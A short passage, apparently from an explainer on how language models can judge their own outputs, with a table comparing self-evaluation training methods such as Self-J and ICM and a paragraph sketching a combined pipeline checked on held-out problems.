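| Self-rewarding training | Write a score that ranks its replies, after fine-tuning | 3,200 instruction examples, and 1,630 evaluations filtered by human rankings |
| Self-J | Compare its reply with a reference answer | Reference answers |
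| Training to verify | Produce both right and wrong solutions, and give a verdict | An answer key |
| Rewarding certainty | Produce solutions that differ in certainty, with right ones tending to be more certain | A stopping point |
| ICM | Predict labels from other labels, for a concept it already represents | Unlabelled examples, a description of the task and a consistency rule |

Researchers could also combine methods to train a base model that can't yet state a useful verdict. The model would first use ICM to label a sample of its own solutions, then learn from those labels to answer "Yes" or "No", and then use these verdicts to choose solutions for further training. At each step, researchers could use a small set of problems with known answers, kept out of the training, to test whether the model still judged its own mistakes better than chance.
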